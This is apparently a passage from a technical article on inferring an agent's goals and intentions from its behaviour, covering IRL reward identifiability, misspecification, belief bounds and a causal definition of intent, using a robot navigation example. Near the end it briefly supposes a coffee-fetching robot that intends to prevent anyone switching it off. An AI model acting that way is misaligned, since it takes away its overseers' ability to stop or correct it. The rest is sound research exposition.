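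Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the problem by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state remains free. They prove that we can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward will then fit both those values and the policy:

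$$f(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

In this formula β is the rationality parameter. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which leads to softmax choices. If we set every $v(s)$ to 0, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by β. For a robot with β = 5 that turns right 97.3 per cent of the time, the reward is −0.005 for turning right and −0.725 for turning left. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimate. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but only by assuming that the robot likes whatever it usually does.

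Better software would not fix this failure, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls "a fact about the model" rather than a flaw in any particular estimator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. Behaviour still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that never occur under the optimal policy.

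Any reward that fits the robot's behaviour is good enough for training a second robot for the same building, but not for predicting what the robot will do in a different one. If we swap the doors at junction 2, a robot rewarded for arriving in B will turn the other way, but one rewarded for the turn itself won't. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may assign any average value to an action.

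### Data and assumptions that narrow the choice

A second environment can separate what an agent gets from an action now from what it expects later. Suppose the robot's log-odds of turning right at junction 1 are

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{left})}=d+\gamma\,(2p-1)\,V$$

where $p$ is the probability that a turn succeeds, $d$ is how much more the robot gets for turning right than for turning left, and $V$ is how much more junction 2 is worth to it than room A. Both $d$ and $V$ are multiplied by β. With $p$ = 0.9, γ = 1 and the usual 97.3 per cent of right turns, the log-odds are 3.6. The robot may simply like turning right ($d$ = 3.6, $V$ = 0), or it may turn right only to get to junction 2 ($d$ = 0, $V$ = 4.5).

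If the floor becomes slippery at junction 1 only, so that $p$ falls to 0.6, a robot that likes turning right will still do so 97.3 per cent of the time. For the other robot, the log-odds of turning right drop to 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, so it turns right only 71 per cent of the time. Similarly, if the discount factor were halved, the other robot would turn right 86 per cent of the time on the dry floor.

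Cao and colleagues prove more generally that we can determine a reward up to a constant if we know the policies of two softmax agents that share it, and their environments or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains intuitively what "enough" means. We can't determine the reward if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

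In practice, the environments should differ a lot, so that a small measurement error doesn't cause a large error in $V$. To find $V$ for the robot, we divide the change in log-odds by twice the change in $p$. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, an error of 0.1 in the measured change in log-odds puts $V$ off by 0.17. If $p$ falls only to 0.88, the same error puts $V$ off by 2.5. Cao and colleagues similarly warn about small errors in estimated policies.

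The theorem also requires every action to have a positive probability, which is a more serious limitation for trained agents. A robot that always takes the action with the larger entry in its table will turn right on both floors, so the second floor adds no information about its goal. For agents like this, Amin and Singh assume that the experimenter can change the environment's dynamics at will. They prove that the number of experiments needed to find every state's reward, up to scale and an added constant, grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

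The investigator also has to know the discount factors. In one test, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) used a small environment with two experts who shared a reward but valued the future differently. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward (up to a constant) reproduced the experts' behaviour, so finding a unique reward did not show that it was correct. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

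An investigator does not always need to know the exact reward. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues study experts who share a reward but act in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues prove that if these environments are varied enough, predictions in a new one are guaranteed to be correct even if the reward is not fully determined.

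A deadline can help identify the reward within a single environment. An agent with ten steps left may act differently from one with two steps left, and the difference reveals how it weighs immediate against later rewards. In 2021, Kim and colleagues proved that behaviour under a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant in environments without chance, provided the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance. Their conditions require that, after some fixed number of steps, the agent could be in any state. In one example with three states, observing the agent over seven steps is enough. The robot's building doesn't meet this condition because the robot is at junction 1 only at the start of a run, so adding any amount to the reward for being there wouldn't change its behaviour.

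Economists more often assume that they know part of the reward. In Rawat and Rust's example of people reading serialised fiction, researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero. If every state has one action with a known reward, they can work out the other rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) generalises this from a single action to a whole policy. Knowing some reference policy's average reward in each state, or its long-run value from each state, is enough.

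Such an assumption is easier to defend for readers than for a trained car. The car's designers may have penalised it for every second of delay, so standing still could have a negative reward rather than zero. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward will still fit the behaviour perfectly, so the fit won't reveal the error.

van der Laan and colleagues also prove that some useful quantities need no such assumption. For a softmax agent, the logarithm of its policy can stand in for the unknown reward when comparing two policies. For example, at junction 2 a robot with β = 5 turns toward B 98.2 per cent of the time, so its log-odds are 4. It gets there nine times in ten after turning right, so "right, toward B" is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 more to it than "right, toward C". Dividing by β gives 0.72, which is the difference between the two policies' chances of reaching B. An investigator could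 use this to measure how much the agent would have given up by acting differently. But the comparison holds only for the same environment and discount factor, and we would get 0.72 whether the robot wanted to reach B or just to turn that way.

Another option is to assume the reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from all the rewards that fit a policy and narrows them down by assuming the true one is sparse (zero almost everywhere) or low-rank (has a simple matrix structure). The sparsity assumption suits an agent with one destination, but it would mislead us about an agent whose designers rewarded many small steps.

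All of these results also assume that the agent knows how its environment works, and most assume that the softmax model describes its mistakes.

### Targets, waypoints and broader goals

If we consider only target sets (a reward of 1 on first arrival and 0 otherwise), we exclude the zero reward, rescaling, added constants, shaping and rewards for the turn itself by assumption, without any evidence against them. A robot that gets 1 for B and 0.5 for C isn't pursuing any target set exactly, although its quotient for B is 1.

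The robot can reach junction 2 and rooms A, B and C, so there are 15 possible target sets. The table lists the score of "right, toward B" for each set, again leaving out the last state of the trajectory.

| Target set | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.8 |
| Junction 2, alone or with B, C or both | 1 | 0.8 |
| B or C | 1 | 0.4 |
| A or B | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| A or C | 0 | 0.8 |
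| A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Five sets that every run reaches | none | 0 |

Six sets have a perfect quotient, and "A or B" comes close. Repeating the run can help distinguish B from "B or C", as in Bayesian goal inference.

Repeated runs can't distinguish the goal "junction 2" from the goal "B or C". The robot must pass junction 2 to reach either room, and from there it always ends up in one of them. Any given policy therefore has the same probability of reaching junction 2 from junction 1 as it has of reaching B or C. The two targets' scopes differ only because the run toward "B or C" includes junction 2, where the outcome is already settled. Under Cano Córdoba and colleagues' thresholds, there is evidence that the robot intended to reach junction 2 but not enough that it intended to reach B or C, even though it can't do one without the other.

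Junction 2 is a waypoint, a state the agent passes through on the way to somewhere else. If every route to a goal leads through one state, the maximum probability of reaching the goal is the maximum probability of reaching that state times the maximum probability of getting from there to the goal. A policy that is best for reaching the goal must then also be best for reaching the waypoint. For instance, if the only way to a car park leads over a crosswalk, a car that drives there as reliably as possible has a perfect quotient for reaching the crosswalk. We would expect that score whether or not the crosswalk was its goal.

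The agent's behaviour after the waypoint is better evidence. If junction 2 were the robot's final goal, it wouldn't matter to the robot where it turned next. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is accordingly lower for junction 2 (0.69 nats) than for room B (1.32 nats). But room B may also be a waypoint, perhaps to the charger inside it. The run ends when the robot enters the room, so we can't tell from the record what it would have done next.

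An agent may also value a waypoint for its own sake. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square, x, and passes through another square, y, when a shortest path leads through it. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps y has a smaller one that the agent collects on the way. The agent behaves the same either way, and only a maze with different walls would show which is true.

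A theorem by Cao and colleagues explains why waypoints make the reward hard to identify. When the reward depends only on the state and the agent has enough different actions, a softmax agent's policy determines the reward up to a constant only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if, from some third state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. Links also chain, so if X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is linked to Z.

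In the building, the robot chooses between room A and junction 2 at junction 1, and between rooms B and C at junction 2. No choice links one pair to the other. We can therefore shift reward from both B and C to junction 2 without changing the policy, as the shaped reward above did. A door from junction 1 straight into room B would link the pairs, because the robot would then have to choose between B and junction 2.

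### Recovering the intended outcome from learned values

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that even an investigator who can read the robot's Q-table, as well as observe its behaviour, cannot in general find the goal there. They define the intended outcome of an action as the future states that the agent's training took into account when it arrived at the action's value.

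In their proof, Yau and colleagues consider an agent that makes two choices, with no randomness or discounting. The first choice leads to state 1 or state 2 and earns nothing. From either state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and each leads to a different final state. Both first actions have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that value at the start can't tell which final state the agent expects to reach. They conclude that nobody can recover the intended outcome after training in any MDP with several optimal policies.

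The conclusion is broader than the proof supports. If two actions lead to the same next state, there are several optimal policies, but the outcome is not in doubt. A single optimal policy doesn't solve the problem either. The robot's entry of 0.81 for turning right would be the same if its reward were in room C, and only the entries for junction 2 would differ.

The argument also assumes that the observer has the learned values but no model of the environment. An observer with both the whole table of values and a model can follow the best action from each state. In Yau and colleagues' example, the table shows that the agent would take the action worth 2 from state 1, and the model shows where that action leads. The tie at the start remains, but the observer can work out the result of either first action.

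A model also helps recover the reward. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value leaves the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a known environment, a Q-function leaves only redistribution undetermined. Shaping no longer causes ambiguity because it changes the values. But the robot's table would have the same values at junction 2, 0.9 and 0.1, whether the robot was rewarded for arriving in B or for turning toward it.

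The impossibility argument therefore doesn't rule out methods that use a correct model, such as the intention quotient. It is stronger against attempts to infer what the agent learned to expect, which may differ from what will happen. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. Its learned values reflected too high a chance of going over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating future games shows what this player will do, but not its mistaken expectation.

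Their remedy is to record outcomes during training. Alongside the Q-table, the program keeps a "belief map" $H(s,a)$, which contains the expected number of future visits to every state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to the map:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If the table and the map both start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-value always equals the sum of the expected visits multiplied by their rewards. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, which start from random values, but Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from them in small tasks.

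For the robot's right turn at junction 1, the map would settle at 0.9 visits to junction 2, 0.81 to room B, 0.09 to C and 0.10 to A. Because it predicts more visits to junction 2 than to B, we can't solve the waypoint problem from these numbers alone and also need the training reward. If the reward is 1 for room B, the whole value of 0.81 comes from B. With the shaped reward, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 comes from junction 2, and the contributions of B and C cancel out. Two robots with identical behaviour would appear to have different intended outcomes just because their designers wrote the reward differently.

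The map also needs a lot of memory because it has an entry for every pair of state-action combinations. For Cano Córdoba and colleagues' traffic model, that would be about 130 billion numbers. The developer also has to decide to keep the map before training starts, so it can't help with a car that has already had an accident unless someone recorded the map in advance.

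## Why the agent's errors and beliefs have to be assumed

Suppose the robot turns right and then toward room C. Its goal may be to reach C. Its goal may also be B, but it navigates badly, perhaps because its training ended too early. Or it may navigate well and have B as its goal, but have a map with the two doors swapped. Most results on reward ambiguity exclude the last two explanations by assumption. Without such assumptions, an investigator has to infer the robot's goal, competence and beliefs from the same two turns.

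### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$. The planner is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π if

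$$p(R)=\pi$$

They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For example, the robot might want room A more than anything but have a planner that returns "right, toward B" regardless of the reward.

The theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy and has a correct model of the environment. Watching the agent in new environments, such as other buildings, narrows down its reward if it always acts optimally. This doesn't help if the planner can make different mistakes in each environment, because each new record is then still compatible with every reward.

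Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with machines that infer what people want in order to help them. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever such a machine does, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward it hasn't ruled out.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A planner that ignores its reward is a silly explanation, and the natural reply is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

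1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for any compatible pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some silly pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and has a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
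3. These silly pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations there are.

They also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex. A realistic account of a person has to include each bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one account adds information that isn't in the behaviour.

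This part of the argument is weaker for trained agents. A training program and its reward formula can be short even if the resulting network has billions of parameters. But running the training program produces the policy, so the policy also has a short description, and so do the silly pairs. The true explanation is then as short as the silly pairs instead of longer, so the investigator still can't use length to choose between them.

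"Hardly more complex" is also true only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. For a policy as short as the robot's, a few extra instructions could change which explanation is simplest, so the argument has force only for complicated agents. Armstrong and Mindermann consider some other measures of simplicity, including ones that count running time, and find that they don't solve the problem.

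### The agent that perfectly minimises the opposite reward

One rival explanation is harder to dismiss. Our robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching B and always takes the highest-valued turn. A second robot gets a reward of −1 for reaching B and always takes the lowest-valued turn. At junction 2, it values the turn toward B at −0.9 and the turn toward C at −0.1, so it turns toward B. At junction 1, it values right at −0.81 and left at −0.09, so it turns right.

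The two minus signs cancel in every building, so no experiment on the robots' surroundings can distinguish the two accounts. Adding both signs takes only a few instructions, so for every reasonable account of an agent there is another of about the same length with the opposite goal. Bayesian goal inference has the same problem. If the hypotheses include both "wants B, β = 5" and "wants to avoid B, β = −5", the two predict every action equally well, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

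For some purposes this doesn't matter. Both robots reliably steer to B, so they have the same apparent goal and rightly get an intention quotient of 1. It does matter to an engineer who wants to repair them. If the engineer makes the second robot choose the highest value, it will start avoiding B. A court might also distinguish between a car built to hit pedestrians and one built to avoid them but with a misplaced minus sign.

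### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these beliefs from observation alone. The researchers call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that an observer given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

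Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent toward higher reward, so a working training program is unlikely to produce an agent that perfectly minimises its reward. This gives an investigator who knows how the robot was trained a good reason to reject the second robot. Someone with only a recording of the robot has to assume that it isn't minimising its reward.

Another source is the agent's performance on tasks where its goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a method that uses such tasks to learn a person's skill at achieving goals and their biases, and then infers their goals in other tasks. Suppose engineers had given robots of the same make the task of reaching room A, and the robots reliably turned right. This make apparently does the opposite of what its goal requires, so our robot's turn to the right, toward B, would be evidence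 that it was trying to stay out of B.

The method assumes that errors carry over from one task to another. This is doubtful for a trained agent, which may perform much better in situations it met often in training than in others. Researchers can also write the errors into the model by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to behavioural psychology as a source of more accurate models, but findings about people's biases may not apply to a driving program.

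### How much a wrong model of errors can matter

A behavioural model is a rule for predicting what an agent with a given reward will do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be if the investigator's model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so picking a reward at random would typically give an error of about 0.5.

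A wrong rationality parameter turns out to be harmless on this scale, as they had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the investigator knows the whole policy, a wrong β makes the inferred reward too large or too small but leaves the ranking alone. (With only a short record, a wrong β can still distort the probabilities of rival goals.)

A wrong discount factor is much worse. However small the mistake, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5. Suppose the robot discounts by 0.89 per step. Besides getting 1 for reaching B, it gets a bonus of 89 on entering junction 2 and loses 100 on leaving it. The loss comes one step after the bonus, so at junction 1 the robot counts it as 89, which cancels the bonus. The robot turns right and then toward B, as it would without the bonus and the loss. An investigator who assumes a discount factor of 0.90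 counts the loss as 90 and calculates that a robot with these rewards would turn left. The investigator therefore rejects the robot's real reward and settles on a different one.

Mistakes about how the environment works have a similar effect. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes it right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Two different rewards both average 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left on this grid, but if the grid weren't slippery, one would reward going right and the other going left. The agent behaves the same way on the slippery grid under both, so an investigator who thinks the grid isn't slippery can infer the opposite of the true reward.

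Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred goal. A softmax robot with β = 5 turns toward B at junction 2 in 51 per cent of runs if it gets 0.01 for reaching B, and in 49 per cent if it gets −0.01. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because adding 1 to the reward for every room makes both rewards large without changing the robot's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious about using IRL to learn an agent's preferences. Their results describe worst cases, though, and some of these are strange. The discounting example needed rewards of about 100 times the reward for reaching B, and a smaller mistake in the discount factor would need even larger ones. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the errors, but then the investigator has to be sure that the true reward is among those left.

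The intention quotient depends on such a limit. It covers only target sets, so a small mistake about how often the robot's turns fail barely changed its scores.

### Inferring a goal when nobody achieves it

An investigator can assume a limit on how much reward an agent's errors lose, without modelling the errors themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds the behaviour of imperfect agents to that of an optimal one. If the investigator knows how far each imperfect agent can fall short of the optimal one, the imperfect agents' behaviour can rule out many reward functions that the optimal agent's behaviour allows.

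Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for an optimal agent. Several agents share a reward, and the investigator declares for each one the largest amount by which its average reward might fall short of the best possible. A candidate reward survives if every agent stays within its limit under that reward:

$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi)-V_R(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every agent } k$$

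Here $V_R(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy π under the candidate reward $R$, $\pi_k$ is the policy of agent $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is that agent's declared limit. Adding an agent can shrink the set of surviving rewards but never enlarge it.

Suppose two robots want to reach the same room. One turns right and then toward C. The other turns left, and if it slips and ends up at junction 2, it turns toward B. The table shows how far each falls short of the best policy for each room.

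| Shared goal | "Right, toward C" | "Left, toward B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 |

If we know that neither robot falls short by more than 0.75, the goal must be B, even though each robot reaches B in only 9 per cent of runs. But the answer depends heavily on the limit. At 0.80, all three rooms are possible goals, and at 0.70, none is. Kim and colleagues' recovery theorem similarly requires the agents' actual shortfalls to be close to the declared limits. It also requires the agents, between them, to expose every seriously wrong reward, though they needn't be good at the task.

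Often many rewards remain possible, including one that is the same everywhere. The method therefore picks the remaining reward that most favours the observed agents over some policy known to be much worse. This step also matters for interpreting the experiments, because they measure how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the inferred reward, and a constant reward would score a perfect 0.

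In a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each agent knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. For maximum entropy IRL, which fits a softmax-like model to all the records together, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This method tends to give high rewards to whatever the agents did often, including their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic tasks that required calls to five tools. It learned from five sources, each of which could use only one tool correctly. On average across different numbers of sources, it scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method.

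These results are encouraging for teaching machines from imperfect examples. But an investigator after an accident has perhaps one car to study and no second agent known to share its goal. Versions of the program saved during training might serve as the other agents. However, the limits are on how much reward each agent loses, and the investigator is still trying to find the reward. Kim and colleagues concede that the limits may be unknown and suggest adjusting them while checking the results on other data, which works when someone can recognise a good result.

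### When a belief takes the place of a goal

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal, because different goals combined with different beliefs can lead to the same action. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is rational under either of two opposite goals. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will.

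Knowing Alice's goal would solve this puzzle, but knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do when its circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer can see the agent's utility (the number it is trying to maximise), its actions and their results. The paper also assumes that the agent always picks the best action according to its world model, which is its picture of how actions lead to outcomes.

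Their main assumption, which they call grounding, is that this world model is correct about the observed environment. For every action, the agent expects the same probabilities the observer would measure. The assumption is plausible if the agent was trained in that environment by reinforcement learning. The observer also needs data on every action, so the agent must have tried them all at some point.

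Then someone changes the environment by fixing one variable at a value $z$. The observer can rule out an action $d^*$ only if some other action $d$ is better in every world model that fits the record. If the utility $Y$ is either 1 or 0 and the agent gets no other information before it acts, the condition is

$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)-1>0$$

The first term is the probability, when the agent takes action $d$, that the variable has the value $z$ and the result is good. The second is the probability, when it takes $d^*$, that the variable has that value and the result is bad. The left side is the smallest advantage that the agent could believe $d$ has over $d^*$ after the change. Only cases that already had the value $z$ count in favour of $d$, because the agent might believe that in all the others $d$ would always fail and $d^*$ would always work after the change.

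### The medical example

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, labelled old and new. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which have blood pressure in a certain range. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. The table shows which treatments work for each type, on record and according to two world models that both fit the record.

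| Patient type | Already in range | On record | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | new | new | new |
| 2 | no | new | neither | old |
| 3 | no | old | new | old |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | new | old |

In the recorded data, the new treatment helps 60 per cent of patients and the old one 40 per cent, so the system prefers the new one. For patients who take the drug, model 1 predicts success rates of 80 per cent with the new treatment and 20 per cent with the old, while model 2 predicts 40 and 80 per cent. For these patients, a system with model 1 would keep using the new treatment, and a system with model 2 would switch to the old one.

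Types 1 and 4, together 40 per cent of all patients, are in the range and do well on the new treatment. Type 1, which makes up 20 per cent, is in the range and does badly on the old one. By the formula, the new treatment's smallest possible advantage is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the old treatment's is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

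The observer in this example knows exactly what the system is trying to maximise, and the system is perfectly rational and right about everything the record covers. The uncertainty comes entirely from what the system believes about a situation that hasn't occurred yet. Even a more one-sided record wouldn't have helped. Only 40 per cent of patients were in the range, so each of the two probabilities in the formula can be at most 0.4. Their sum can therefore be at most 0.8, but it has to exceed 1.

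The robot example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose we know the robot wants to reach B, and the floor at junction 2 is wet on one day in ten. If a cleaner starts drying the floor every day, we can rule out the turn toward C, because 0.81 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. If the cleaner instead starts wetting it every day, the sum is 0.06 + 0.06 − 1 = −0.88, and we can't rule out either turn. Turning toward B also worked better on the wet days in the record, but the robot might believe that wetting the floor on an otherwise dry day would reverse its turns.

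That would be an odd belief, but the bounds allow for every logically possible belief. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the observer knows something about the causes at work or has seen the agent in several environments. Weaker assumptions loosen them. If the system's beliefs about the recorded environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the medical bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own version of the patient's health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the recorded successes, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no record can rule out any action.

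Some questions about intent remain open even without a change. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent fair if it believes that a decision would have the same expected utility for a person if that person belonged to a different group. They prove that every record of behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes this about all its decisions, so an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an agent meant to be unfair in this sense.

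### What this does to the graded scores

An agent can have a low intention quotient for its own goal because it is unable to reach it. A robot whose goal is B, but which turns toward C because its training ended early, scores 0.05 for B, the same as a robot whose goal is C. Under the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, both robots show "evidence of non-intentional behaviour" toward B.

Inability can also produce a middling score. Suppose rooms B and C swap doors at random each morning, and the robot can't read the signs. It turns right and then picks a door by tossing a coin, so it reaches B with probability 0.45 from junction 1 and 0.5 from junction 2. The best policy uses the signs and reaches B with probabilities 0.81 and 0.9. Measured against that policy, the robot's quotient is about 0.53, although it is doing everything it can to reach B.

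The analyst can correct for this by leaving the signs out of the model. Both doors then lead to B half the time, and no policy could do better than the robot, so its quotient is 1. The average scope is only 0.2, so there is still not enough evidence for a verdict, but now for the right reason. But to do this, the analyst has to know that the robot can't read. If it can read and doesn't care where it ends up, 0.53 was the better description.

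A high quotient can come from a false belief. Suppose the robot wants C but has a map with B and C swapped. It turns right and then toward B, and gets a quotient of 1 for B, the room it was trying to avoid at the last junction. Cano Córdoba accepts a similar result for the car that misreads speed signs. That is reasonable if the question is how dangerous the car is, but not if a court has to distinguish an intended harm from a mistake. Altered scenarios may make the problem worse, because if the robot has the same wrong map in all of them, it scores 1 every time and the investigator becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

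In Bayesian goal inference, each hypothesis can at least include the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot's map has B and C swapped, whatever its goal. With equal priors for the three rooms and β = 5, the probability of room B after the two turns toward B is about 0.92 instead of 0.97, and that of room C is about 0.07 instead of 0.02. If we think the chance of a swapped map is 20 per cent, the probability of C is about 0.21.

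More runs in the same building wouldn't remove this doubt, because "wants B with a correct map" and "wants C with a swapped map" predict the same turns. After a thousand identical runs, C would still have the probability we gave the swapped map at the start, whether that was 5 or 20 per cent. A robot that was still learning would presumably notice that it kept arriving in the wrong room, but one that had finished training would not.

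## Changing the environment to see what the agent was after

Changing the building might distinguish the robot that looks up its turns in a table from the one that plans a route to room B on a map. Suppose a porter waits at the end of each run and carries the robot from wherever it stopped to room B. A robot that turned right to get to B no longer has any reason to turn right. If it knows about the porter and still turns right, it was probably after something else.

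*The Reasons that Agents Act* bases a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. This test holds one chosen outcome fixed and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes, whereas averaging over altered scenarios scores the same policy again under different circumstances.

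### Means and side effects

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

A reach-probability score can't make this distinction. If a fire always leads to both results and nothing else leads to either, the two results get the same intention quotient and scope of agency.

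The test detects what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. By this test, a person who bombs a plane for the insurance does not intend the passengers' deaths. A court might well want to count those deaths as intended, and for that purpose the quotient's failure to separate the two results is an advantage.

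The test counts the steps toward a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. The robot could skip any of these steps if someone else guaranteed it, so by this test it intends all of them.

In the running example, suppose the robot with the map wants to reach B, and that it learns of every change to the building and then replans. It chooses according to the softmax model with β = 5.

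| What someone guarantees | Turns right at junction 1 | Turns toward B at junction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| The floor of room B squeaks | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| The robot gets to junction 2 | 50% | 98.2% |
| The robot ends up in B | 50% | 50% |

The quotient was 1 for the squeak, for junction 2 and for room B. Under the test, the squeak is a side effect, but junction 2 and room B both count as intended. The last row shows whether junction 2 was only a means, because a robot whose goal was junction 2 itself would keep turning right even with the porter waiting to take it to B. The same approach distinguishes the goal "junction 2" from the goal "B or C", which repeated runs in the unaltered building could never do.

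### The causal model behind the definition

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities with arrows showing what affects what. Each variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from a random input and the variables that point to it. In the robot's model, the decision is the choice of policy, and the random inputs determine whether each turn works. A "setting" fixes all the random inputs, for example so that both turns work. An intervention replaces one of the functions, for instance with one that makes the floor squeak in every run.

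Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ one of a set of reference policies it could have followed instead. The agent intended the outcomes $Y$ in the settings $W$ if, for some $\hat\pi$,

$$E_\pi[U]\;\le\;E_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\right]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were the same as under π.

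For the robot, the left side of the condition is 0.81. The policy "left, toward C" normally gives 0.01. If we fix arrival in B for the setting in which both turns work, this policy gives 0.82, so the condition holds. If we fix only the squeak, no alternative gives more than 0.09.

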